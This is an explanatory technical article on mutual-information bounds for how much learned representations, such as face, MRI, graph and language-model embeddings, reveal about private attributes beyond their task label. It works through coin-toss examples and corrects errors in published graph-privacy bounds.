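# Mutual-information bounds on what a learned representation reveals beyond its task label

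## Representations, private inputs and mutual information

A representation is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes from an input, such as a photograph, a medical scan or a page of text, as an intermediate step in predicting something about it. It is also called an embedding or a feature vector. Companies and hospitals now often share representations instead of raw data because they take up less space and sharing them seems safer. But someone who obtains the vector may be able to work out facts about the person whose data produced it that are unrelated to the model's purpose. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures in bits how much the vector reveals, and a mutual-information bound is an upper limit on that amount.

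X is the input, Z is the representation, Y is the label the representation is meant to predict, and A is the private variable that should stay hidden (some papers call it S).

### What an attacker does with a released vector

In the usual setting, a user wants a service provider to predict Y. The user's device runs the first part of the model and sends Z to the provider's servers, while X never leaves the device. Engineers call this model partitioning. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that a provider that sees only Z can use the data only for the agreed task. Hospitals rely on a similar hope when they release embeddings of scans so that other hospitals can train small models on them.

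The attacker is whoever holds Z, which may be the provider itself, a partner hospital or a thief. The attack takes no special skill. The attacker gathers their own inputs for which they know A, runs them through the same model, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict A from the resulting vectors. They then apply that classifier to the Z they want to read, without needing the original X. The defender may not even know which A to protect. *Variational Leakage* (Atashin, Gündüz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a defender who tries to hide gender while the attacker wants identity or facial emotion.

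Song and Shmatikov (2019) give the standard example of this worry in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained a small network to tell men from women in face photographs, took the output of its last internal layer, and trained a second network to predict race from it. On new photographs, the second network was right 62.18% of the time, while always guessing the most common race would have been right 42.52% of the time. The difference of about 20 percentage points is the attacker gain, which is how much more often an attacker guesses A correctly with Z than without it.

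Gender and race were barely associated in the data, so a correlation between them does not explain why the gender features also revealed race. Song and Shmatikov measured a Cramér's V of 0.035, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Even when they trained the gender classifier on faces of a single race, the attack predicted race with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy on faces of four races. In another set of photographs, a gender classifier's features could be used to identify which of 500 people was pictured 33.65% of the time, compared with 1.42% for guessing.

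One method for reducing the leak during training added a penalty on a computable stand-in for the mutual information between the representation and race. Race accuracy fell to 53.30%, which removed a bit under half of the attacker's gain. Gender accuracy fell modestly, from 90.38% to 88.15%.

Recent results suggest that much larger pretrained models have the same problem as those small networks. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, tested five pretrained encoders on two collections of brain scans. At best, a simple classifier recovered the patient's recorded sex from the embedding with a balanced accuracy of 90.9% in one collection and 95.5% in the other, where 50% is chance. The most similar embedding came from another scan of the same patient up to 99% of the time, although none of the encoders was trained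 to identify patients.

### Entropy, mutual information and the rules they obey

Each of these percentages describes one attacker, and somebody may later build a better classifier. A defender would prefer a statement that covers every possible attacker, and can use information theory to express one. As an example, let the input X be the results of two tosses of a fair coin, the private variable A the first toss, the label Y the second toss, and the representation Z the number of heads.

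Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone observes it:

H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂ (1/p(a))

Pinkard and Waller (2022) explain in *A visual introduction to information theory* that ruling out half of the probability yields one bit. One fair toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and X, which consists of two tosses, has 2 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) The conditional entropy H(A|Z) is the average uncertainty about A that remains after someone sees Z. If Z, the number of heads, is zero or two, then A, the first toss, is certain. If Z is one, which happens half the time, the first toss is still fifty-fifty, so H(A|Z) is 0.5 bits.

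Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty:

I(A;Z) = H(A) − H(A|Z)

For the coins this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. When A is private and Z is released, I(A;Z) is the total leakage. It is symmetric, never negative, at most H(A), and zero only if A and Z are independent. Pinkard and Waller stress that mutual information captures any statistical dependence, whereas correlation captures only linear relationships. This matters for privacy because an attacker can use a nonlinear classifier.

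Conditional mutual information is the same drop for someone who already knows a third variable:

I(A;Z|Y) = H(A|Y) − H(A|Y,Z)

This is the excess leakage, the number of bits Z reveals about A to someone who already has the label. In the coin example it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, since the second toss and the number of heads together determine the first toss. That is twice the total leakage, so knowing the label can increase how much Z reveals about A. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives a more extreme example. Two independent fair tosses share no information, but each reveals the other to someone who knows whether they differ, so the mutual information rises from 0 to 1 bit. A small total leakage is therefore no evidence of a small excess leakage.

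The chain rule adds up information from several sources:

I(A;Y,Z) = I(A;Y) + I(A;Z|Y)

The label leakage I(A;Y) is 0 here because the tosses are independent, so I(A;Y) + I(A;Z|Y) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit. Taking Z before Y splits the same total differently, giving I(A;Z) + I(A;Y|Z) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit.

A Markov chain, written A → X → Z, is a sequence in which Z depends on A only through X:

p(z|x,a) = p(z|x)

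The number of heads is an example, because it depends on the first toss only through the pair of results. A model that computes Z from X also produces such a chain, even if it uses random noise, provided the noise is drawn independently of A and X.

The data processing inequality holds for every Markov chain:

I(A;Z) ≤ I(A;X)

The proof applies the chain rule to I(A;X,Z) in two ways. Expanding with X first gives I(A;X) + I(A;Z|X), where the second term is zero because the variables form a Markov chain. Expanding with Z first gives I(A;Z) + I(A;X|Z), where the second term cannot be negative. The two sums are equal, so I(A;Z) is at most I(A;X). For the coins, X contains 1 bit about the first toss and the number of heads contains 0.5 bits. Reducing that number further, to "at least one head" or "none", leaves 0.31 bits.

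An attacker's guess is computed from Z, so it cannot contain more information about A than Z does, however much computing power or auxiliary data the attacker uses. The same reasoning gives I(A;Z) ≤ I(X;Z), which means that Z cannot reveal more about A than it reveals about the input X, whatever A is. Atashin and colleagues use this inequality to argue that a defender who does not know the attacker's target should limit I(X;Z) rather than I(A;Z).

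### Attributes and links

The private variable can be an attribute or a structure. An attribute is a single fact about a person, such as race or sex. It usually takes few values, so its entropy is low. For example, a variable with five categories has an entropy of at most log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

A graph's structure is its pattern of connections. The nodes might be people and the links friendships or payments. The adjacency matrix records the links in a table with one row and one column for each node, with a 1 where two nodes are linked and a 0 where they are not. A graph neural network takes this matrix and some features of each node as input. *Beyond Homophily* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes rounds of message passing, in which the network updates every node's vector by combining it with the vectors of its neighbours. After a few rounds, the network predicts each node's label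 from its vector.

A person's vector in such a network is computed partly from their friends' vectors, so it can reveal who those friends are. An adjacency matrix is also part of the input, whereas an attribute typically influences the input or correlates with it. The chain therefore starts from the pair (A, X), where X now denotes the node features alone.

A graph can also contain far more information than a single private attribute. A thousand people form 499,500 possible pairs. If each pair is linked with probability one in a thousand, independently of the rest, the adjacency matrix has an entropy of about 5,700 bits. One bit of leakage would be enough to reveal a binary attribute whose two values are equally likely, but it would be a tiny fraction of this graph's entropy.

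### The claim that noise removes only the excess

A representation that predicts its task label also leaks information about any private attribute associated with that label. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) study chest X-ray embeddings that hospitals might share for detecting a collapsed lung. The private attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which is strongly associated with that diagnosis. Anyone who learns the diagnosis can therefore make a fair guess about the tube without looking at the embedding. He and colleagues call this imputation and distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is what the embedding reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A defender who wants the diagnosis to remain predictable can at most remove the conditional leakage.

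Many defenders propose adding random noise to the computation. They claim that the noise removes the information Z holds about A beyond Y but leaves the information Z holds about Y, so that I(A;Z|Y) shrinks towards zero while I(Y;Z) stays about the same. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) make this claim in *On Strengthening and Defending Graph Reconstruction Attack with Markov Chain Approximation* for a graph defence that deletes links at random.

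Suppose the defender in the coin example releases both tosses, but flips each result with a probability of 11%. The information about the label and the excess leakage both fall from 1 bit to 0.5. If the defender instead replaces the first toss with a fresh one and leaves the second alone, the excess leakage is zero and the label is intact. The claim is true of the second design and false of the first because of where the noise was added. It is obvious which coin toss to randomize, but nobody can point to the pixels in a photograph of a face that carry information about race and not gender, so the training procedure has to find a way to separate them, if one exists.

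For the claim to amount to protection, four things have to hold:

1. There must be a valid identity that splits the total leakage into the part the label gives away and the excess. Plain subtraction is not always safe. In the original coin example, total leakage minus label leakage is 0.5 bits, and the excess leakage is 1 bit.

2. The noise must act on the quantity that the attacker sees. Noise that a defender uses in training and then switches off leaves Z a fixed function of the input. Protecting one vector may also do little for its neighbour. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, trained a language model that summarises hospital notes so that one of its internal vectors revealed recorded race at close to chance level. An average of the model's vectors over the whole prompt still revealed substantially more.

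3. The estimate of the leakage must be an upper bound. A classifier that fails to recover A proves only that this classifier failed. What the defender needs is an upper-bound certificate, a computable number that the true leakage cannot exceed whatever the attacker does.

4. The bits must translate into attacker success. Patients care how often a stranger will guess right about them, and mutual information is an average over the whole population. Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, point out that it bounds the probability of a correct guess without determining it, so two representations with the same leakage in bits can leave an attacker with different odds.

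## Leakage the label forces, and leakage beyond it

A defender who wants Y to stay predictable has to accept whatever Y itself reveals about A. Setting the chain rule's two ways of splitting I(A;Y,Z) equal separates that part of the leakage from the rest:

I(A;Y) + I(A;Z|Y) = I(A;Z) + I(A;Y|Z)

Moving one term across gives the splitting identity:

I(A;Z) = I(A;Y) + I(A;Z|Y) − I(A;Y|Z)

The total leakage is the label leakage plus the excess leakage, minus a correction. The correction, I(A;Y|Z), is the information the label would add about A for someone who already knows Z. The identity holds for any three random variables, however the model computes Z. For the two coins, it gives 0.5 = 0 + 1 − 0.5.

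Subtracting the label leakage from the total therefore understates the excess by exactly I(A;Y|Z). The subtraction is safe only if that term is zero or the defender can show it is small.

### The floor under a sufficient representation

In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) call a representation Z sufficient if I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y), meaning that Z keeps all the information the input X contains about the label Y. Because the model computes Z from X, this is equivalent to I(X;Y|Z) = 0, which means that X provides no further information about Y once Z is known.

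Suppose that A is part of the input, or that the input determines it. If the whole input adds nothing about the label, then A adds nothing either, so I(A;Y|Z) = 0 and the identity becomes

I(A;Z) = I(A;Y) + I(A;Z|Y) ≥ I(A;Y)

The label leakage is a lower bound on the total leakage of a sufficient representation, and any leakage above that bound is excess.

The floor of I(A;Y) holds in general only if A carries no information about the label beyond what the input already carries. If A always equals the label but the photograph shows neither, a constant Z is sufficient, because the input contains no information about Y to keep. That Z leaks nothing, although I(A;Y) is a full bit. The condition is plausible for a chest tube, which is visible on an X-ray. A patient's income, however, might be related to a diagnosis in ways the scan does not show, and the floor for income would then be lower than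 I(A;Y).

### A worked example

Let Y be a fair bit, let A agree with Y 75% of the time, and let the input X contain both. Write h(p) for the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability p. The label leakage is

I(A;Y) = 1 − h(0.25) = 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits

The table applies the identity to three representations of this input. In its last row, A and Y are instead independent fair bits, and Z is A xor Y, which is 1 if A and Y differ and 0 if they match.

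| Representation Z | I(Y;Z) | Total I(A;Z) | Label I(A;Y) | Excess I(A;Z\|Y) | Correction I(A;Y\|Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 1 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0 | 0 |
| (Y, A) | 1 | 1 | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0 |
| A | 0.189 | 1 | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0 |
| A xor Y, with A and Y independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both Z = Y and Z = (Y, A) are sufficient, and a provider that checks only prediction accuracy can't distinguish them. An attacker who sees Y guesses A correctly 75% of the time, while one who sees (Y, A) is always right.

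The xor row is Tulsiani's example of the two tosses, with Z as the released bit. It works like a one-time pad with the label as the key, and a partner hospital with the diagnoses on file would have that key. In this row the total is smaller than the excess. For Z = Y the total is larger, so neither quantity bounds the other.

If the representation Z is sufficient, the correction is zero, so the excess equals the total leakage minus a fixed label leakage and can't exceed the total. This bound doesn't apply to the xor bit, which is useless for predicting Y and so isn't sufficient. A defender who measures a total leakage near zero can conclude that the excess is also near zero only after checking that Z keeps all of the input's information about the label.

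Real models are never exactly sufficient. Since I(A;Y|Z) can't exceed H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing Z, a weaker floor always holds:

I(A;Z) ≥ I(A;Y) − H(Y|Z)

If a classifier predicts a fair binary label from Z with 99% accuracy, H(Y|Z) is at most h(0.01), or 0.081 bits. In the worked example, that still forces at least 0.108 bits of leakage. At 95% accuracy, H(Y|Z) could be as high as 0.286 bits, which is more than the label leakage, so this version of the floor gives no positive lower bound. The correction may be much smaller than H(Y|Z), but we can't tell from accuracy alone.

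Algorithmic fairness researchers use the same two conditions under other names. If I(A;Z) = 0, every prediction a classifier makes from Z is independent of A, which is demographic parity. If I(A;Z|Y) = 0, predictions are independent of A among people with the same true label, which is equalised odds. Z = Y satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity, because it assigns label 1 to 75% of one group and 25% of the other.

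### When the attacker already has the node features

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues stated the lower bound as a theorem for graphs, where the input is a pair (A, X) of links and node features. Under the theorem, any sufficient representation Z of a graph with label Y has I(A;Z) ≥ I(A;Y), with equality exactly when the excess leakage is zero. They call Z sufficient when I(Z;Y) = I(A;Y), and their proof treats A → Z → Y as a Markov chain. That assumption may not hold, because Z also depends on X, and Y can depend on A other than through Z.

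The theorem has a small counterexample. Let A and X be independent fair bits, let the label be the pair Y = (A, X), and let Z = X. Z and A each carry 1 bit of information about the label, so Z passes the test. The theorem then implies a leakage of at least 1 bit, but the leakage is zero because X is independent of A.

The 2026 paper by Zhou and colleagues repairs this by conditioning everything on the features. The splitting identity holds just as well for someone who already knows X:

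I(A;Z|X) = I(A;Y|X) + I(A;Z|Y,X) − I(A;Y|Z,X)

Sufficiency now means I(Z;Y|X) = I(A;Y|X). In words, Z adds as much to the features, as a predictor of the label, as the links do. The last term is then zero, which gives

I(A;Z|X) ≥ I(A;Y|X)

with equality only if I(A;Z|Y,X) = 0. In the counterexample, Z = X adds nothing to X, while A adds a full bit, so Z fails the new test and the contradiction disappears. Another repair is to demand that Z keep everything that A and X jointly say about the label. This restores the original floor as well, because A is then part of the input that Z has to summarise.

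The conditional version also better describes attackers who already know something about the data. If a social network's profiles are public but its friendships are private, the harm is what Z reveals about friendships to someone who has already read the profiles.

Two remarks in the 2026 paper by Zhou and colleagues are wrong because conditioning can raise mutual information as well as lower it. The first is that the conditional floor I(A;Y|X) is in general smaller than I(A;Y). If A and X are independent fair bits and Y = A xor X, then I(A;Y) is 0 and I(A;Y|X) is 1 bit, so publishing the features raises the floor from zero to all the information in A. The second is that I(A;Z) is an upper bound on I(A;Z|X) when links and features are independent. The paper's own rearrangement of the chain rule gives the reverse, I(A;Z) ≤ I(A;Z|X). If Z = A xor X, a penalty on I(A;Z) would be zero even though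 anyone with the features could recover A from Z.

They acknowledge that their networks fall well short of the exact sufficiency in the theorem. The networks classify roughly 70–85% of nodes correctly, and the floor drops by I(A;Y|Z,X), which they don't estimate.

### One bound for every private attribute

A defender who doesn't know which attribute the attacker is after needs a limit on the excess leakage about any attribute at all.

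The starting point is an identity that Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, used for a different purpose. Fischer, a researcher at Google, suspected that image classifiers are easy to fool because they retain too much information about their inputs, and wanted a training objective that removes the surplus. Suppose that Z depends on Y only through X, as it does when the model computes Z from X with independent noise. Then I(Y;Z|X) = 0. Expanding I(X,Y;Z) in both orders gives I(X;Z) + 0 on one side and I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y) on the other, so

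I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z)

The left side measures how much Z reveals about the input to someone who knows the label. The right side is a subtraction, and this time it is exact.

Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck trains a model to minimise I(X;Z|Y) − γ·I(Y;Z), where γ sets the weight on information about the label. Substituting I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z) gives I(X;Z) − (1+γ)·I(Y;Z), which is the older information bottleneck objective, I(X;Z) − β·I(Y;Z), with β = 1 + γ. The two objectives have the same solutions, but I(X;Z|Y) is easier to interpret than I(X;Z). Its target is zero, so its value is the number of surplus bits that remain. The best value of I(X;Z) for a given task is I(X;Y), which the designer usually doesn't know.

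Fischer calls the ideal outcome, I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z), the minimum necessary information. If the input determines the label, as in image collections where each picture has a single label, a powerful enough model can get close to this ideal on its training data. With noisy labels, the ideal may be impossible to reach. If the input is just the bit A, and Y matches it 75% of the time, the two values of A give different odds for the label, so a sufficient Z has to distinguish them. Z then reveals all of A, so 0.811 bits of excess leakage are unavoidable.

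To turn the identity into a privacy bound, let A be any variable such that Z depends on A and Y only through X. Expand I(A,X;Z|Y) in both orders:

I(X;Z|Y) + I(A;Z|X,Y) = I(A;Z|Y) + I(X;Z|A,Y)

The second term on the left is zero by assumption, and the last term on the right can't be negative. Therefore

I(A;Z|Y) ≤ I(X;Z|Y)

A doesn't appear on the right side, so one number limits the excess leakage about race, identity, mood and anything else that reaches Z through the input, and the defender doesn't have to specify the attribute. No smaller bound holds for every A, because A could be the whole input, in which case the two sides are equal. For a graph, where A is itself an input, (A, X) replaces X on the right.

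This improves on the bound that Atashin and colleagues use for an unknown attribute, I(A;Z) ≤ I(X;Z). Their bound counts the bits that the task needs. With ten equally common classes that the input determines, a sufficient representation has I(X;Z) of at least log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and a limit of 3.32 bits is worthless for a binary attribute. I(X;Z|Y) leaves the task's bits out and can fall to zero. Dropping the correction from the splitting identity gives a matching limit on the total:

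I(A;Z) ≤ I(A;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

Because the bound covers every attribute, it is often loose for the one that matters. If ten irrelevant fair bits are added to the input of the worked example and everything is released, the excess leakage about A is still 0.811 bits, while I(X;Z|Y) is 10.811 bits. For a binary attribute, H(A|Y) is at most 1 bit, and the bound is informative only when I(X;Z|Y) is below H(A|Y), which is hard to achieve with a vector of hundreds of coordinates.

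Atashin and colleagues call I(X;Z|Y) the redundant information, meaning information the task doesn't need, and in 2023 Zhou and colleagues used "redundancy" in the same sense for graphs. The word has a nearly opposite meaning in partial information decomposition, a framework for dividing up what several sources reveal about a target. Kolchinsky (2024) explains in *Partial information decomposition* that redundancy there is information about the target that each source holds, and synergy is information that only the sources together hold. With A as the target and Y and Z as the sources, the 0.189 bits leaked by Z = Y are pure redundancy, while the xor bit is pure synergy and counts entirely as excess leakage.

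### Attributes unrelated to the label

Achille and Soatto proved a special case of the all-attributes bound before Fischer's paper appeared. A nuisance, in their terms, is a variable N that affects the input but is independent of the label, such as the rotation of an object that a model has to name. For a sufficient representation they show that

I(N;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y)

Because N and Y are independent, the splitting identity gives I(N;Z) ≤ I(N;Z|Y). The all-attributes bound gives I(N;Z|Y) ≤ I(X;Z|Y), and Fischer's identity rewrites the right side as I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z). Since Z is sufficient for Y, I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y), so I(N;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y).

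They also show that the bound is nearly tight. For any discrete label Y, one can construct a nuisance N such that Y and N together determine the input X, and the leakage about N is within H(Y|X) of the limit. If the input determines the label, the leakage equals the limit. In the worked example, N is 1 when A and Y disagree and 0 otherwise. It is 1 a quarter of the time whatever the label is, and Y and N together determine A. Releasing Z = (Y, A) reveals all 0.811 bits of N, which matches the limit of 1.811 − 1 = 0.811 bits. The excess leakage about A can therefore be seen as information about whether a particular person differs from what their label suggests.

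A sufficient representation that keeps as little about the input as possible is therefore also the one least sensitive to nuisances. Achille and Soatto conclude that a designer who wants a model to ignore lighting or background can reduce the information in Z instead of listing such things. They illustrate this with a network that recognises 40 attributes of faces and a second network that draws new faces from the first one's representation. As they tightened a limit on the information in the first network's weights, the drawings kept the person's hair colour, sex and expression but changed the background and hairstyle. The drawings show what one generator could recover, so they don't bound what an attacker could recover.

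Most private attributes, including the chest tube, are not nuisances in this sense. If an attribute A is associated with the label, a representation Z with I(A;Z) = 0 must lose some information about the label.

### A term that remains when A replaces X

Fischer's subtraction does not generally hold when the private variable replaces the input, so the excess leakage I(A;Z|Y) need not equal I(A;Z) − I(Y;Z). If it did, a defender could lower it by reducing the total leakage and increasing the information about the label, which training objectives already do. Zhou and colleagues justified their graph defence this way in 2023, writing that balancing I(Y;Z) against I(A;Z) aims to minimise I(A;Z|Y).

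Expanding I(A,Y;Z) in both orders shows what is missing:

I(A;Z|Y) = I(A;Z) − I(Y;Z) + I(Y;Z|A)

The last term, I(Y;Z|A), was zero with X in place of A because a model that computes Z from X has no other source of information about Y. But A is usually a small part of what determines Z, so Z can contain much information about the label that A doesn't. I(Y;Z|A) then grows along with I(Y;Z) and can cancel the benefit.

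The damage can be complete. Suppose the label consists of three independent fair bits, Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃, and A matches Y₁ 75% of the time.

- Releasing Z = Y₁ gives I(Y;Z) = 1 bit, a total leakage of 0.189 bits and no excess.
- Releasing Z = (Y₂, Y₃, N), where N says whether A and Y₁ disagree, gives I(Y;Z) = 2 bits and a total leakage of 0. The excess is 0.811 bits, the most it could be.

Moving from Y₁ to the longer vector improves both numbers in the objective but raises the excess leakage from zero to its maximum. Anyone who later learns the label can recover A exactly.

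In the 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues write out the identity with the extra term and call their earlier interpretation "only partial". That interpretation is correct if the representation stays sufficient throughout, because the excess is then the total minus a constant. Neither representation in the example is sufficient. A model that gives up accuracy for privacy is by definition moving away from sufficiency, so the defender can't assume that the representation will stay sufficient.

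### How much labels reveal about links

For a graph, the floor I(A;Y) measures how much the nodes' labels reveal about which nodes are linked. To quantify it, Zhou and colleagues use a block model, a random graph in which the probability of a link depends only on the labels of its endpoints. Each node receives a label at random. Two nodes are linked with probability p_in if they share a label and p_out if they don't, independently of all other pairs given the labels. Information is in nats here.

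For a single pair of nodes i and j, the information between the link and the two labels is

I(A_ij; Y_i, Y_j) = α·D(p_in‖p̄) + (1−α)·D(p_out‖p̄)

Here α is the chance that two random nodes share a class, and p̄ = α·p_in + (1−α)·p_out is the overall link probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)) measures how much a yes-or-no event with probability p differs from one with probability q.

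A cruder lower bound, 2α(1−α)Δ² with Δ = p_in − p_out, shows how the quantity scales. It follows from Pinsker's inequality, D(p‖q) ≥ 2(p−q)². The bound does not depend on the sign of Δ, so for the same α and |Δ| it is equal whether like or unlike nodes are more likely to connect. Since α(1−α) is at most 1/4, the bound is at most Δ²/2.

The paper fits the model to three standard test graphs. Cora is a network of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, Polblogs has 1,490 political blogs from two camps, and Texas is a small web graph whose links mostly join pages of different classes. The table compares the printed values, in nats per pair, with the values the formulas give for the same printed link probabilities.

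| Graph | p_in, p_out | Pair information, printed | Pair information, recomputed | Pinsker bound, printed | Its maximum, Δ²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.0028, 0.0004 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Polblogs | 0.043, 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.0106 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Texas | 0.008, 0.021 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The Polblogs figures are consistent if the two camps are equal in size. The printed Pinsker values for Cora and Texas are larger than the formula allows for any mix of classes. The Texas value also exceeds the printed quantity it is supposed to bound from below. The Texas pair information looks more than ten times too small for any α between 0.2 and 0.8.

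Cora's printed value of 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ requires an α of about 0.43, but its seven classes give about 0.18. The printed link probabilities are also doubtful. With α = 0.18, they imply that 0.08% of pairs are linked, but Cora has 5,278 links among 3.67 million pairs, or 0.14%. Zhou and colleagues' 2023 dataset statistics put 81% of the links within a class. These figures give a p_in of about 0.0065 and a p_out of about 0.00033, which raise the pair information to roughly 1.4 × 10⁻³ nats, nearly three times the printed value.

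The 2026 paper adds up the information from all pairs to get a figure for the whole graph. This sum is an upper limit on I(A;Y), because different links partly repeat the same information about the labels. For Polblogs it is about 12,210 nats. But mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, and 1,490 binary labels have an entropy of at most 1490·ln 2, or about 1,033 nats. The printed limit is about twelve times this entropy limit, which requires no model. For Cora the printed sum is 1,905 nats, below the entropy limit of 2708·ln 7, or about 5,270. With the corrected pair information, the sum is about 5,000 nats, so close to the entropy limit that it barely constrains I(A;Y) further.

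These sums are upper limits, so they can't confirm that the unavoidable leakage is substantial, although Zhou and colleagues take them as confirmation. The lower limit they prove for the whole graph is the information in a single pair, about 0.011 nats for Polblogs. Splitting the blogs into 745 separate pairs, which are independent under the model, raises this lower limit to about 8 nats.

Their conclusion is still probably right for Polblogs. Under the fitted model, a blog has on average about 32 links to its own camp and 2 to the other, so the links almost determine which blogs belong together. I(A;Y) must then be close to its ceiling of 1,033 nats. The same model gives the adjacency matrix an entropy of about 110,000 nats, so the labels force the release of only about 1% of it. Nearly everything else that a Polblogs representation might reveal about individual links would be excess.

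The paper also makes a rougher comparison without the block model. It scores pairs of nodes by the similarity of their vectors, or by whether their labels match, and reports how often a linked pair outranks an unlinked one. On Cora the vectors achieve about 0.77 and the labels about 0.82. The vectors probably score lower because comparing them by similarity is a weak attack, which misses links that a better one might find. Treating the scores as measures of information would instead imply that the vectors leak less than the labels and that the excess is negative.

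Polblogs has no node features, so the relevant floor is I(A;Y). Each paper in Cora has 1,433 features, and for an attacker who has them, the floor is I(A;Y|X). Zhou and colleagues leave estimating it to future work.

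## How injected noise limits the information in a representation

The all-attributes bound, I(A;Z|Y) ≤ I(X;Z|Y), helps a defender only if its right side is small. In a deterministic network, which always computes the same representation from the same input, the right side is usually infinite. For example, if a network takes one real number and doubles it, anyone who sees the output can recover the input to any number of decimal places, and each additional place adds about 3.3 bits.

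Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove that under two assumptions, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights in a deterministic network. The input must have a continuous distribution, and the activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum, must be smooth and always rising. The theorem also covers the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values, but not the ordinary ReLU, which sets them to zero.

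If the input can take only finitely many values, I(X;Z) is finite but no more useful. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that, with strictly increasing activation functions, I(X;Z) equals H(X) for almost all weights, so training can't lower it. A layer with few neurons doesn't help, because tiny variations in its outputs can still encode the whole input. Computers store numbers with finite precision, which limits the leak, but the limit for 128 single-precision numbers is 4,096 bits, too large to protect anyone.

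When I(X;Z) is infinite, the bound gives no information about how much an attribute leaks, though a binary attribute still can't leak more than one bit. If the network maps different inputs to different representations, then I(A;Z) = I(A;X) and I(A;Z|Y) = I(A;X|Y) exactly, so releasing the representation reveals as much as releasing the photograph.

### The dispute over compression

In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a network first gains information about its input and then, in a longer "compression" phase, loses the part it doesn't need. For a while this made it seem that ordinary training might remove the surplus by itself. Their small network had 4,096 equally likely input patterns, and they sorted each neuron's output into one of 30 bins to get a finite measurement.

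Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the effect and traced it to the bins. The network used tanh activations, which flatten out near −1 and 1. As the weights grew during training, more outputs fell on the flat parts and into the same bin. The compression phase disappeared with ReLU activations. When Saxe and colleagues made the bins as fine as machine precision, the information in most layers stayed at 12 bits, which is log₂ 4096, throughout training.

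Goldfeld and colleagues gave a better explanation of the binned measurements. Representations of inputs from the same class move closer together during training, so more of them fall into the same coarse bin and the measured information drops. But an attacker reads the exact values, and without noise, two vectors that differ only in the sixth decimal place are as distinguishable as two that lie far apart.

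### Language models keep the whole prompt

The theorem for continuous inputs doesn't apply to text, which is discrete. For text, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the standard decoder-only transformer gives different prompts different internal vectors at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). This is true even though the model contains steps that look as if they discard information. The result holds with probability one if the initial weights come from a continuous distribution and training takes finitely many steps of gradient descent.

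The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' states as a function of the weights. This function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. Random initial weights therefore give the prompts different states with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a step of gradient descent can't map a region of positive volume into the set where the distance is zero.

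They also searched six models for collisions and found none among about 5 billion pairs of prompts. In one such test on Llama-3.1-8B, the closest last-layer states were 0.62 apart, far above the collision threshold of one millionth.

For any attribute that the prompt determines, a deterministic state therefore has the maximum excess leakage, H(A|Y). This quantity doesn't measure how easily an attacker can extract the attribute. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 20-token prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. Their algorithm needs the states at every position of a layer. They give no efficient method for the last state alone, although that state identifies the prompt in principle. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that the models are invertible only over real token sequences. If arbitrary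 vectors are allowed as inputs, the same layers map many of them to one output.

Small disturbances don't prevent the attack, because recovery still succeeds if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states. Rounding the model's weights to four bits didn't stop it either, and the rounded model is still deterministic. A defender needs to add enough randomness to make distinct states hard to tell apart.

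### Noise as a channel

Information theorists call a random rule that turns a signal into an output a channel. Let the signal S = f(X) be the network's vector of d coordinates, and let the defender release

Z = S + N

where N is Gaussian noise, independent of everything else, with variance σ² in each coordinate. Someone who knows X is uncertain only about N, so I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(N), with H now standing for the continuous version of entropy. Among all distributions with given variances and correlations, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. Replacing the true distribution of Z by a Gaussian can therefore only raise the answer, which gives

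I(X;Z) ≤ Σⱼ ½·log₂(1 + λⱼ/σ²) ≤ (d/2)·log₂(1 + s)

Each λⱼ is the variance of the signal along one of its principal directions, and the signal-to-noise ratio s is the average of λⱼ/σ². The second inequality is an equality if the signal has the same variance in all directions.

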